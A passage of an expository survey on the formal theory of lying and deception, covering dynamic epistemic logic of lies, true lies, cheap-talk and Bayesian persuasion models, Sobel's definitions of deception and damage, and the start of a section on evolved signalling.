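Here $R_s$ and $R_b$ are the two agents' sets of arrows before the announcement, and a prime marks the sets after it.

In the model of the seller and the buyer, the seller's arrows lead from each of the two worlds back to itself, and the buyer's lead from each world to both. Suppose that the machine is faulty and the seller says "it is sound". He believes this only in the sound world, so the buyer loses her two arrows to the faulty world. Her remaining arrows both lead to the sound world, so she has the credulous receiver's two false beliefs, that the machine is sound and that the seller believes it is. The seller still believes that the machine is faulty, and he also believes that he has deceived her.

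When the machine is sound and its owner honestly says "it is sound", the statement deletes the same arrows as the lie. The two cases differ only in which world is the actual one, and the buyer cannot tell which it is.

The liar need not be an agent in the model. In the simpler logic from *On the Logic of Lying*, an unseen announcer addresses all the agents. Van Ditmarsch compares the announcer to God when it tells the truth and to the devil when it lies. The announcer knows which world is actual, so its lies are false statements, and it cannot bullshit because it is never unsure about anything.

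The seller's lie cannot be represented as a lie by this announcer with the content "the seller believes it is sound", although the corresponding method works for honest statements. The seller hears the announcement too, and it deletes his arrow from the faulty world to itself, which was his only arrow there. An agent with no arrows believes every sentence, because he considers no world possible in which the sentence is false. The seller would therefore believe both his own lie and its negation. This failure is van Ditmarsch's main reason for developing a separate logic in which the liar is one of the agents.

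### The axiom for belief after a lie

Write $[\text{lie}_s\,\varphi]\,\psi$ for "if the seller is in a position to lie that $\varphi$, then $\psi$ holds after he does so", and $[\text{honest}_s\,\varphi]\,\psi$ for the same thing with an honest statement. The central axiom is

$$[\text{lie}_s\,\varphi]\,B_b\psi \;\leftrightarrow\; \big(B_s\neg\varphi \to B_b[\text{honest}_s\,\varphi]\,\psi\big)$$

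The left side has a lie where the right side has an honest statement. After being lied to, the buyer believes whatever she previously thought would hold after an honest statement of the same sentence. The matching axiom for the seller's own beliefs has a lie on both sides, because he knows he is lying.

The axiom does not guarantee that she believes the lie. Suppose she also considers a third world possible, where the machine is faulty but the seller thinks it is sound. When he says "it is sound", she keeps her arrows to the third world and to the one where the machine is sound. She now believes that he thinks it is sound, but she doesn't know whether he is right. In this logic, a lie therefore reliably gives the hearer a false belief about what the speaker thinks. Whether she also forms a false belief about the machine depends on how competent she thinks he is.

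Logicians call this a reduction axiom because it moves the announcement inside the belief operator, where it applies to a shorter formula. Similar axioms deal with "not" and "and". Once the announcement reaches a plain fact such as $p$, it can be dropped, leaving only its precondition, because talking does not change the machine's condition. Repeating these steps turns every formula about announcements into an equivalent formula about beliefs alone. Logicians already had a complete proof system for formulas about beliefs, meaning one that can prove every formula that is true in all models, so the extended logic is complete too. Everything the logic can express about beliefs after a lie can therefore be expressed in terms of beliefs before it.

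The completeness result holds for arbitrary Kripke models and for agents who are aware of their own beliefs. It fails if the agents must also have consistent beliefs, because a lie can make a credulous agent's beliefs inconsistent, and the resulting model no longer meets that requirement. Van Ditmarsch also claims completeness for models in which all beliefs are correct. But a successful lie creates a false belief, so his reason for excluding models with consistent beliefs seems to apply to these models too.

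He gives a second proof that treats the announcement as a small model with three possible events: an honest statement, a lie and bullshit. The seller knows which is happening, while all the buyer's arrows lead to the honest statement. To combine this model with the original, one pairs each world with the event that can happen in it, which gives (sound, honest) and (faulty, lie). The buyer's only arrow from (faulty, lie) leads to (sound, honest), so the result is the same as before. Completeness follows because the general logic of such "action models" was already known to be complete.

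### Hearers who already believe the opposite

So far the buyer has had no opinion about the machine. Now suppose the seller lies to her on Monday, saying "it is sound", and confesses on Tuesday that it is faulty. Van Ditmarsch defines three kinds of addressee, who end up with different beliefs after the confession.

| Addressee | Rule | After Monday's lie | After Tuesday's confession |
|---|---|---|---|
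| Credulous | Accepts everything | Believes it is sound | Believes everything, including contradictions |
| Sceptical | Rejects what contradicts her beliefs | Believes it is sound | Still believes it is sound |
| Revising | Accepts it and gives up old beliefs that conflict | Believes it is sound | Believes it is faulty |

The credulous buyer's beliefs become inconsistent because the lie left her with arrows only to the world where the gearbox is sound, and the confession deletes those arrows. The confession is honest, but a lie would have had the same effect if she had inspected the gearbox beforehand.

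Scepticism keeps the buyer's beliefs consistent but gives the first speaker an advantage. A buyer who has already seen the broken gearbox doesn't believe the lie, but one who hears the lie first stays deceived even if the seller confesses. She believes that he thinks the machine is sound, so she takes his confession for a lie. The models also become larger, because the seller can no longer be sure whether she believed him, and his arrows have to allow for both possibilities. An announcement to two sceptics requires seven cases even when the announcer is outside the model. A sceptic who rejects a statement can also change her mind about other people, since she may wonder whether the other hearer believed it.

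For the revising buyer, van Ditmarsch uses models that rank the possible worlds by plausibility. The buyer believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds, and knows only what is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Announcements reorder the ranking instead of deleting arrows. When she hears one, she considers honesty the most plausible explanation, then bullshit, then lying. This keeps her beliefs consistent, but the logic needs extra operators for what she would believe if she learned something else. She is still easy to fool. If the seller said "it is sound" again on Wednesday, she would change her mind back, like the characters in the film *The Invention of Lying*, who believe the liar's latest claim even when he has just said the opposite. She can't be fooled about what she knows, because no announcement can restore a world she has ruled out.

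*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything else. The inspiration was Coup, a game in which players lie about their cards and can challenge each other to reveal them. A player who hears "I have clubs" and later "I don't have clubs" concludes that someone is lying. The logic allows a sentence to be true, false or both, so the two announcements don't rule out a world where "she has clubs" is both. The contradiction stays confined to that claim, and looking at the card can resolve it.

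This is simpler than ranking worlds, but it is not yet a full theory of lying. In one version, where announcements delete worlds, a lie is indistinguishable from a mistake or a malfunction. Representing a deliberate lie requires deleting arrows again, and recovering from the resulting conflict takes more machinery. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch leave the full analysis of Coup to later work. Another recent extension, *Beyond the Spell* (2024), applies dynamic logic to misdirection.

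### The consecutive-numbers riddle

A riddle from the 1950s shows how much a lie can convey when people reason about each other's knowledge. Someone whispers a natural number to Anne and another to Bill. Both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, which we can write as (2,3). Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4. The worlds that matter form a chain:

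$$(0,1) \;-\; (2,1) \;-\; (2,3) \;-\; (4,3) \;-\; (4,5) \;-\; \cdots$$

Bill cannot tell (0,1) from (2,1), Anne cannot tell (2,1) from (2,3), and they continue to alternate along the chain.

If both are honest, Anne first says she does not know Bill's number. This rules out (0,1), because with 0 she would know he had 1. Bill replies that he does not know hers either. This rules out (2,1), because with 1 he would have learned that she had 2. Anne can now say she knows his number, which is 3. Bill can then say he knows hers too, because she would still be unsure if she had 4.

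Now suppose Anne opens with the lie that she knows Bill's number. She could say this honestly only in (0,1), which Bill has already excluded because he has 3. If he is credulous, he loses all his arrows. Anne could not have predicted this because, for all she knew, Bill had 1, in which case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

A sceptical Bill rejects the lie and still thinks that Anne has 2 or 4. Van Ditmarsch adds that Bill has an informal reason to favour 2. If Anne had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and that her lie could not work. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that people lie in order to be believed, which the logic cannot express.

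Bill can lie more successfully. Suppose Anne honestly says that she does not know his number, and he falsely replies that he knows hers. After her first statement, his claim could be honest only in (2,1). Anne had considered (2,1) and (2,3) possible, so she keeps only her arrow to (2,1) and concludes that he has 1. She announces that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake. If Anne had 4, she would have seen through his claim and still not known whether he had 3 or 5. Bill can therefore work out that she has 2, so his lie that he knew her number has become true.

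This last inference works only if Anne is sceptical. Van Ditmarsch presents the example with credulous agents, but a credulous Anne with 4 would have lost all her arrows when Bill lied. She would then believe everything, including that she knew his number, and could make the same announcement, so Bill could not tell whether she had 2 or 4.

Bill can also tell that Anne was mistaken rather than lying, because they both know how the game started. Hearers usually lack such shared knowledge. If a hearer's beliefs about the facts and the speaker may be false, she cannot reliably tell a lie from a mistake.

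### Lies that become true

Bill's lie became true because of what Anne said next. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, study statements that become true simply because someone announces them. They use the announcer outside the model, so a lie is just a false statement. Writing $[\varphi]\psi$ for "after the announcement of $\varphi$, $\psi$ is true", a formula is a true lie if

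$$\neg\varphi \to [\varphi]\,\varphi$$

holds in every model of the kind considered. "The machine is sound" does not qualify, because announcing it repairs nothing. A true lie has to be at least partly about beliefs.

Suppose the machine is faulty, the buyer is undecided, and the announcer says "it is sound, or you believe it is" ($p \vee B_b\,p$). Both parts are false. The buyer knows that she doesn't believe the machine is sound, so she reasons that if the statement is true, the machine must be sound. She accepts the statement and comes to believe the machine is sound, which makes the second part true even though the machine is still faulty.

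"You believe it is sound" ($B_b\,p$) also becomes true whenever it is announced when false, but only because the buyer ends up believing everything. She knows that she does not believe it is sound, so the announcement deletes all her arrows. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore pay special attention to believable true lies, which the hearer considers possible beforehand.

They compare true lies with three other kinds of formula:

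| Before the announcement | After it | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Successful | $p$ |
| True | False | Self-refuting | $p \wedge \neg B_b\,p$ ("it is sound and you don't believe it") |
| False | True | True lie | $p \vee B_b\,p$ |
| False | False | Impossible lie | $p$ |

If Kripke models can have any arrows, the only true lies are formulas that can never be false. The proof starts with worlds where the agent has no arrows. An announcement changes nothing there, so a true lie must already be true. Next come worlds whose arrows lead only to worlds of the first kind. The formula is true in all of those, so announcing it deletes no arrows, and it must again already be true. Repeating the argument covers every model with finitely many levels. The result also holds for infinite models, because a formula's truth at a world depends on only finitely many levels.

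When agents are consistent and aware of their own beliefs, true lies and the other three kinds all exist. For a single hearer, Ågotnes and colleagues give a test that identifies the believable true lies from their written form alone. The test adapts a method that Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard developed for successful formulas. No such test is known for several hearers.

They had expected every true lie to also be successful, but found a counterexample. Its main part amounts to "either the machine is sound and you are undecided, or it is faulty and you believe it is sound". If the machine is faulty, the statement is false when an undecided buyer hears it, but hearing it leads her to believe that the machine is sound, which makes the statement true. If the machine is sound, the statement is true at first and becomes false because she is no longer undecided.

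For any infinite sequence of "true" and "false", there is a model in which repeatedly announcing one formula gives it exactly those truth values in turn, even if all the agents have consistent beliefs. But no formula that can be false will, in every model where it is false, stay false after one announcement and become true after a second. Such a formula would still be false after the first announcement, so the same rule would require it to stay false after the second.

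Some lies come true because they change the world, not only beliefs. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, two friends are hesitating about a party. Someone lies privately to each of them that the other is going, so both go. The model represents this by combining private announcements with changes to the facts. Ågotnes and colleagues doubt that the old Chinese story of Pang Juan fits the definition. His enemy carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree, and when the general lit a torch to read it, the waiting troops attacked and he killed himself there. The torch gave away his position, so any other text would have worked as well.

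### Leaving out intention and probability

Van Ditmarsch starts from the traditional definition of lying, which includes the intention that the hearer believe the lie, but then sets that intention aside. He defends this by comparing it to the standard theory of belief revision, which describes how people fit new information into their beliefs but not why they accept it. The defence works well for the effect of a lie, because the buyer's arrows change in the same way whether the seller wants her money or is covering for a colleague.

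It is less convincing as a reason for leaving intention out of the definition of a lie, because the comparison concerns the hearer and lying depends on the speaker. The seller who jokes about moonlight meets the precondition for lying, just as he met Caminada's definition. Van Ditmarsch also acknowledges that the logic has no explicit notion of agency. It cannot distinguish a seller's lie from an event that nobody caused and that he and the buyer observe differently.

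The models also lack probabilities. Agents believe a lie completely or not at all, and hearing it from a second person makes no difference. Hearers usually believe what they are told, which is reasonable because, as Van Ditmarsch points out, lying is the exception and detecting it takes effort. But the buyer in our example has a reason to be careful, because she knows that sellers profit from calling faulty machines sound. The plausibility models can represent a buyer who ignores sales talk completely, if she considers honesty, bullshit and lying equally plausible, but not one who knows that sellers of faulty machines lie one time in five and works out that she should still buy.

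## Deception as a strategy in sender–receiver games

A buyer who knows how often sellers lie can work out how much to trust the word "sound". Game theorists also try to explain why sellers would lie at that rate when the buyer knows what they stand to gain. In the cheap-talk game from the opening section, no message can lead to a sale in equilibrium, because the seller wants one whatever the machine's condition. Most senders and receivers have less opposed interests, and in 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how this affects their messages.

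### Why partial conflict makes messages coarse

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver responds by choosing a number. The sender always wants a somewhat higher number than the receiver would choose if she knew the state.

Suppose that a machine's quality θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the buyer decides how large an order to place. Her ideal order is θ, the seller's is θ + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual order and their ideal one. Exact reports of quality cannot be credible, because if the buyer believed them, a seller whose machine has quality 0.5 would report 0.6.

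Vague reports can work. Let the seller say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at $c$. The buyer then orders the average quality for the word she hears, which is $c/2$ after "low" and $(1+c)/2$ after "high". The words are stable if a seller exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which one he uses, so his ideal order must lie halfway between the two:

$$c + 0.1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so } c = 0.3$$

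The buyer orders 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A seller with quality 0.2 could get the larger order by saying "high", but 0.65 is so far above his ideal of 0.3 that he prefers the smaller order. He stays honest because, with only two messages available, he cannot exaggerate slightly.

If the seller wants an amount $b$ higher than the buyer does, the same calculation shows that each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, three intervals would have lengths $a$, $a + 0.4$ and $a + 0.8$, which add up to more than 1, so this pair can use at most two words. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, they can use only one.

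The lost detail leaves both sides worse off. The buyer's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they could not communicate and zero if she knew the quality. The seller's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if she knew the quality. Before he learns the quality, he would therefore prefer to be forced to report it honestly.

### What a seller gains from commitment

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender announces in advance how his messages will depend on the state, and he cannot depart from this policy once he has seen the state. The seller could make this commitment by handing every machine to an independent inspector who follows a published procedure.

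An inspector who always told the truth would bring a sale 30 per cent of the time. The seller can double that. Let the inspector call every sound machine "sound", and also 3/7 of the faulty ones, chosen at random:

$$P(\text{“sound”}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac37 = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{sound} \mid \text{“sound”}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

The buyer purchases when her probability that the machine is sound is 0.5. Out of 100 machines, she buys 30 sound ones and 30 faulty ones, and correctly rejects the other 40. No policy can sell more, because her probability must be at least 0.5 whenever she buys and must average 0.3 over all messages, so she can buy at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of the time.

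At exactly 0.5 the buyer is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the seller prefers. A seller who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can have the inspector pass slightly fewer faulty machines. Either way, almost all the benefit goes to the seller. The buyer's gains on the 30 sound machines cancel her losses on the 30 faulty ones, so she is no better off than if she had bought nothing.

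The policy depends entirely on the commitment. Without it, the game is cheap talk again and there are no sales.

### Sobel's definitions

The buyer knows the inspector's procedure and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Whether the 30 false certificates deceive her depends on the definition of deception. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) defines lying, deception and damage for games of this kind.

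In Sobel's definition, whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the actual state. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is true if the actual state is among those listed and a lie if it isn't, and it is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. The sender's intention doesn't matter, so a false statement made as a joke is also a lie. To support his definition, Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker thinks it false, and the speaker means to deceive. People most often classified as lies the four stories in which the speaker thought the statement false. Intention also influenced the ratings, so the experiment supports Sobel's choice of main criterion but not his decision to use it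 alone.

Deception concerns the receiver's beliefs. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for her probabilities after message $m$. The message is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent another message $n$, after which she would have given θ some positive probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,\quad \rho(\theta) = 0$$

Here ρ is a probability distribution that assigns zero probability to the true state. The beliefs after $m$ are the beliefs after $n$ scaled down by $p$, with the freed probability reassigned to false states. Sobel proves an equivalent condition that is easier to check: the odds of the true state against each false state are no higher after $m$ than after $n$, and they are lower against at least one.

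The false certificate is deceptive by this test. The machine is faulty, and the buyer gives that fact a probability of 0.5 after hearing "sound", but would have given it a probability of 1 if the inspector had reported "faulty". The formula holds with $p = 0.5$ and a ρ that puts all probability on the machine being sound. Some economists would not call a lie deceptive when the receiver reasons correctly, but Sobel's definition applies to each case separately.

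When the machine is sound, the same word leaves the buyer with the same doubt, but it does not deceive her, because the inspector had no better message to send. The only other message, "faulty", would have made her certain of something false.

A message is *strongly* deceptive if the beliefs after $n$ lie on a straight line between the beliefs after $m$ and certainty of the truth:

$$\mu(\cdot \mid n) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid m) + (1-p)\,I(\cdot \mid \theta), \qquad 0 \le p < 1$$

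Here $I(\cdot \mid \theta)$ means certainty that the state is θ, and the two messages must lead to different beliefs. The definitions coincide when there are two states but can differ when there are three. Suppose the gearbox is broken and an honest hint would leave the buyer with the beliefs in the top row.

| Her beliefs after | Sound | Gearbox broken (true) | Pump broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest hint | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
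| A deceptive message | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| A strongly deceptive message | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Both messages lower the probability she assigns to the gearbox. The strongly deceptive one leaves the ratio of the two false states at three to two, while the other shifts her belief towards "sound" in particular.

### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

Because the definition compares messages, no sender can deceive a receiver who draws the same conclusion from every message. If every seller says "sound" and the buyer's probability would stay at 0.3 whatever she heard, sellers of faulty machines lie without deceiving her.

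This verdict depends on how the buyer would interpret a message she never hears. Suppose she would believe a seller who said "faulty". He would still make no sale, and nothing that anyone says or does would change. But saying "faulty" would now bring her closer to the truth, so by Sobel's definition every owner of a faulty machine deceives her. Sobel describes a similar case and remarks that the deception has no consequences, but it is still awkward for a definition of deception to depend on her response to an unsent message.

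In cheap talk, the words are arbitrary. Swapping the words "low" and "high" in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium in which every statement is literally false but the buyer understands it perfectly.

True statements can deceive in several ways. If the buyer would believe the whole truth, then any message that leaves her in doubt, including a true statement or silence, is deceptive. A seller who truthfully says "the pump works" about a machine with a broken gearbox deceives the buyer if she would have believed him about the gearbox. The definition therefore covers half-truths and much of what the logic BIC classifies as withholding. In Sobel's earlier model, from 1985, a hostile sender deceives the receiver by making true reports that persuade her he shares her interests, and later exploits her trust.

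Sobel's definition compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with the receiver's prior. A statement that raises the buyer's probability for the actual fault from 0.2 to 0.6 leaves her better informed, but it still counts as deceptive if another available statement would have raised it to 1. Sobel considers using the prior as the standard instead, but rejects the idea partly because a sender might then be unable to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid it by choosing the message after which the receiver gives the true state the highest probability. That message cannot be deceptive, because a deceptive message always leaves this probability lower than some alternative would.

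### When deception does damage

Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an action that was better for her in the actual state. The false certificate is both deceptive and damaging, because the buyer pays for a faulty machine she would have refused after an honest report.

The two properties need not go together. For the buyer of the machine with the broken gearbox, replacing the pump would cost 1 if the pump is fine and bring a net gain of 5 if it is broken. After the honest hint, she replaces it because 0.2 × 5 exceeds 0.8, and she wastes her money. After the deceptive message in the middle row, 0.12 × 5 is less than 0.88, so she avoids the pointless repair.

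Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message damages any receiver who responds optimally, whatever her preferences, provided that no action that is optimal after it would also be optimal after the alternative. Only messages of this kind are damaging for all possible preferences. For ordinary deception, he must assume that each state has exactly one correct action and that every other action is worthless. Under that assumption, and ignoring ties between equally good actions, the receiver never does better after the deceptive message than after the alternative. When sender and receiver have identical interests, no equilibrium message does damage.

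At exactly 0.5, buying and refusing are both optimal for the buyer who sees the false certificate. Refusing would also be optimal after an honest report, so the theorem's condition about optimal actions isn't met and the theorem doesn't apply. She loses money only because she breaks the tie by buying. If the inspector passes slightly fewer faulty machines, buying becomes her only optimal action and the theorem applies.

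Damage can also occur without deception. In the example with orders, a seller with quality 0.31 truthfully says "high", and the buyer orders 0.65. Had he said "low", she would have ordered 0.15, which would have suited her better. But "low" would also have convinced her that the quality was below 0.3, ruling out the true state. By Sobel's definition, "low" is therefore no closer to the truth, so "high" doesn't deceive her. The definition treats all false states alike, so believing that the quality is 0.29 when it is 0.31 is as bad as believing that it is zero. Sobel acknowledges this problem and suggests counting nearby errors as smaller where states have a natural order.

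Sobel (2023) took up that suggestion in a later talk, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, which replaces the single definition with a family of them, each matched to a class of decisions. Within a class, a message is deceptive exactly when it makes some receivers worse off and none better off.

| What the buyer decides | A message deceives her if another message would have … |
|---|---|
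| Whether to buy | made her less confident in a bad purchase, or more confident in a good one |
| Which product to buy | improved the odds of the truth against some other states and worsened them against none |
| How much to buy, when quality is the lowest she thinks possible | shifted her probabilities towards lower qualities |
| Anything at all | moved her beliefs straight towards the truth |

The third row describes exaggeration when a more moderate exaggeration was available. The last row describes strong deception, the most cautious choice for a regulator who knows nothing about the buyers. Sobel describes harm to the receiver as a consequence of deception rather than part of its definition. But "deceptive" then has no single meaning, and the same message about a machine can deceive a buyer who is choosing between products without being deceptive in the strictest sense.

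The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, includes harm in its definition of deception. A practice must mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and have a material effect on that consumer. One of Sobel's cases is Kellogg's claim that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 per cent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. Kellogg based the claim on a study, and the FTC did not call it literally false. But half the children in the study had shown no improvement, and only about one in ten had improved significantly. Kellogg could have described the evidence in full instead, so the advertisement was deceptive in Sobel's sense, and it harmed parents by leading them to buy too much cereal.

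Heavy penalties for deception can help buyers by forcing sellers to reveal everything. Sobel warns that these penalties can also harm both buyers and sellers if disclosure is so expensive that honest sellers leave the market.

### Bluffs and the cost of lying

Sobel describes a bluff as deception that benefits the sender, but his formal definition is narrower. He calls behaviour a charade when the sender would want to change it if the receiver already knew the state, and he defines a bluff as a charade that also deceives. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand is bluffing, because she would not do so if her opponents could see her cards. Students who take costly degrees only to prove their ability are performing a charade, but they are not bluffing if the degrees reveal their ability accurately.

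Under the formal definition, the seller's false certificate is not a bluff, although it deceives the buyer and earns him a sale. A bluff must be a charade, and the certificate is not one. If the buyer already knew that the machine was faulty, she would refuse it whatever anyone said, so calling it "sound" would leave the seller no worse off. By the same argument, no cheap-talk equilibrium contains a bluff.

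A cost of lying changes this. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to the seller and lying lowers his payoff by $k$, somewhere between 0 and 1, through fines or discomfort. There is now an equilibrium without any inspector. Owners of sound machines always say "sound", and owners of faulty ones say it 3/7 of the time. When the buyer hears "sound", she again assigns probability 0.5 to the machine being sound, and she buys with probability $k$. An owner who lies gains $k$ on average from the possible sale and loses $k$ from lying, so he is indifferent between lying and confessing and is willing to do each some of the time.

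The lie is now a bluff, because the seller would not bear the cost of lying if the buyer knew the truth. Trade also resumes, with a sale taking place with probability $0.6k$, or 30 per cent of the time if lying costs half the value of a sale. On average, the buyer still gains nothing unless lying costs more than a sale is worth, in which case nobody lies and she buys only sound machines.

When the seller can choose how much to exaggerate, costs lead to inflated language instead. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani analysed a game of this kind in 2007. In the example with orders, let the seller name a quality $m$ and pay $k(m-\theta)^2$ for misstating it. If the buyer corrects for the exaggeration and orders exactly θ, a slightly higher claim brings him a slightly larger order, which is worth $2b$ to him per unit. It also raises his lying cost by $2k(m-\theta)$ per unit.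 The two balance when

$$m - \theta = \frac{b}{k}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the seller overstates the quality by 0.2, except near the bottom of the scale, where he overstates it less. He advertises a machine of quality 0.4 as "0.6", and the buyer subtracts 0.2. Every such claim is a lie, but the buyer isn't deceived because he corrects for the exaggeration. The seller bears a penalty for exaggerating and gains nothing from it, but he can't stop on his own, because the buyer would read an honest "0.4" as 0.2. A credulous buyer who took "0.6" literally would be deceived.

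This account assumes that a seller can always make a higher claim. Kartik (2009) studied what happens when there is a highest possible claim. Sellers of the best machines then make the same highest claims, and the buyer can't tell their machines apart, however much lying costs. Inflated claims therefore tend to be uninformative at the top of the range, where a buyer looking for the best machine most needs information.

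### When to reveal, hide or randomise

The inspector told the truth about sound machines and randomised its reports on faulty ones. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, ask when a committed sender should do this rather than reveal everything or keep quiet. Their receiver guesses the state and scores 1 if she is right and 0 otherwise. With two states, this gives the same threshold of 0.5 as the buyer's rule.

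When one of two states is more likely than the other, how much the sender should reveal depends on the states in which he wants the receiver to be wrong. If he wants her to guess correctly in both, he should reveal everything. If he wants her to be wrong in the less likely state, and wants this at least as much as he wants her to be wrong in the more likely one, he should hide everything, because she will then guess the more likely state. In the other cases he should randomise. The seller should randomise because a sound machine is the less likely state, and he wants the buyer to recognise a sound machine but also to mistake a faulty one for sound.

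The seller does much better by randomising. If he always sends the same message for the same state, he either reveals the machine's condition and sells 30 per cent of the time, or hides it and never sells. To sell 60 per cent of the time, he has to send different messages about identical faulty machines.

With more states, the sender can also group several of them under one truthful but vague message, as in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Despite the enormous number of possible policies, Kazıklı and colleagues show that a finite search is enough, because the sender only needs to consider messages that leave the receiver certain of one state or evenly divided among several. With three states, that leaves seven possible beliefs: three certainties, three even splits between two states, and one even split among all three.

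There are tests for whether randomising helps the sender. If full revelation is the best policy without randomising, checking pairs of states is enough. If silence is the best policy without randomising, the sender has to check larger groups too, because mixing three states may help even when mixing any two does not.

Kazıklı and colleagues call grouping "truthful information hiding" and randomising "misinformation". They use "misinformation" in a special sense, since messages in their model have no accepted meaning and so cannot be false. Sobel's definition still supports the distinction. Under a policy without randomness, each state produces only one message, and every other message in use rules that state out. The sender therefore has no other message that would bring the receiver closer to the truth, so he never deceives her. Randomising makes deception possible because the same state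 can then produce messages that reveal more or less.

### Zero-sum games

In the 2026 paper, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the sender in a zero-sum game should reveal nothing, because information can only help the receiver make choices that are better for her and worse for him. A sender who reveals nothing cannot deceive the receiver. This seems to contradict Sobel's remark that senders who randomise in the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are, except in unusual cases, bluffing.

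The theorem covers payoffs that depend only on the state and the receiver's action, so the message itself does not affect them. In poker it does, because a bet raises the amount at stake. In a small version of the game, two players each put 1 into the pot, and one of them draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak. She may then bet 1 more. If she does, her opponent can fold, or can match the bet and see the card. If she doesn't bet, the card decides who wins the pot.

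In equilibrium, the player who sees the card always bets when it is strong and bets one time in three when it is weak. Her opponent matches two bets in three. A bet raises his probability that the card is strong from 0.5 to 0.75. When she bets on a weak card, she therefore moves his belief away from the truth, which he would have known for certain if she hadn't bet. She has deceived him even though the game is strictly zero-sum. If bets cost nothing and did not change the stakes, she would bet on every weak card too, and he would learn nothing from a bet.

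So the two claims are compatible, but they concern different games. Poker does not fit Sobel's basic model either. In that model, the receiver's payoff does not depend directly on the message, so in a zero-sum game the sender's payoff doesn't either. His remark applies to games in which the receiver sees an action that directly affects the players' payoffs.

### Lying, leaking and hidden sources

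In all these games, the receiver knows who is speaking. Disinformation campaigns also deceive people about the speaker's identity, sometimes while spreading true information. In 2016, Russian military intelligence published hacked Democratic Party documents on DCLeaks, a website that hid their origin. One game-theoretic model includes the choice of identity in the sender's strategy, which gives the sender four options.

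| | The sender's identity is open | The sender's identity is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True information | Leak | Seed |
| False information | Lie | Smear |

"Lie" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and covers only falsehoods from an open source. Leaks and lies go through news organisations that check facts, which always let leaks through but let a lie through only with probability $g$. Seeds and smears reach the receiver directly, through websites and accounts that the sender controls. The receiver sees which channel an item came through but not whether it is true, and she wants to believe truths and reject falsehoods. The sender loses if she believes a leak, because it reveals a secret he wanted to keep, and gains if she believes a seed. He also prefers her to believe a lie from a respectable newspaper rather than a smear from an anonymous account.

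The receiver can't tell whether an item is true from the channel it came through. If only truths came through the press, the receiver would believe everything there, and a sender would use the press to spread falsehoods. In equilibrium, the sender therefore sends both true and false information through both channels. Lies in the press work only if true leaks also appear there, because nobody would believe an openly sourced story if such stories were never true. Leaks that would hurt the sender more are less likely to be believed, which fits the common suspicion that a sensational leak is too good to be true.

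An item is equally likely to be true in either channel, but receivers don't believe the two equally often. Let $v$ be what the sender gains when receivers believe a lie rather than a smear, and $u$ what he loses when they reject a falsehood. They believe hidden sources more often than the press if

$$g > \frac{u}{u+v}$$

If $v$ and $u$ are equal, this happens whenever more than half of all lies get past the fact-checkers. This is the model's proposed explanation for online echo chambers, where people readily accept claims from unreliable sources.

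The explanation is weaker than it sounds because receivers in this equilibrium are indifferent between believing and disbelieving each item, so they have no reason of their own to favour the anonymous account. The inequality contains only the sender's payoffs and the skill of the fact-checkers. Receivers believe hidden sources more often because the sender would otherwise stop mixing his strategies and the equilibrium would break down. That is a mathematical requirement, not a motive that anyone in an echo chamber could have.

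## Deceptive signals without minds

Sellers and buyers choose their strategies, but payoffs can also shape behaviour that nobody chose. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly surely does not intend to produce a false belief. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory that would apply even to bacteria, so he defined deception by a signal's effects on probabilities and payoffs.

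### How a signal acquires meaning

The games Skyrms used come from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 assumed that sender and receiver choose their strategies rationally. As Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Behaviour that succeeds becomes more common, which can be enough to give a signal meaning.

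Suppose a monitoring program detects whether a machine is sound or faulty, and shows a green or red light. A controller program, whose only input is the light, either runs the machine or stops it. Both programs score a point if the controller runs a sound machine or stops a faulty one. At first, neither colour means anything.

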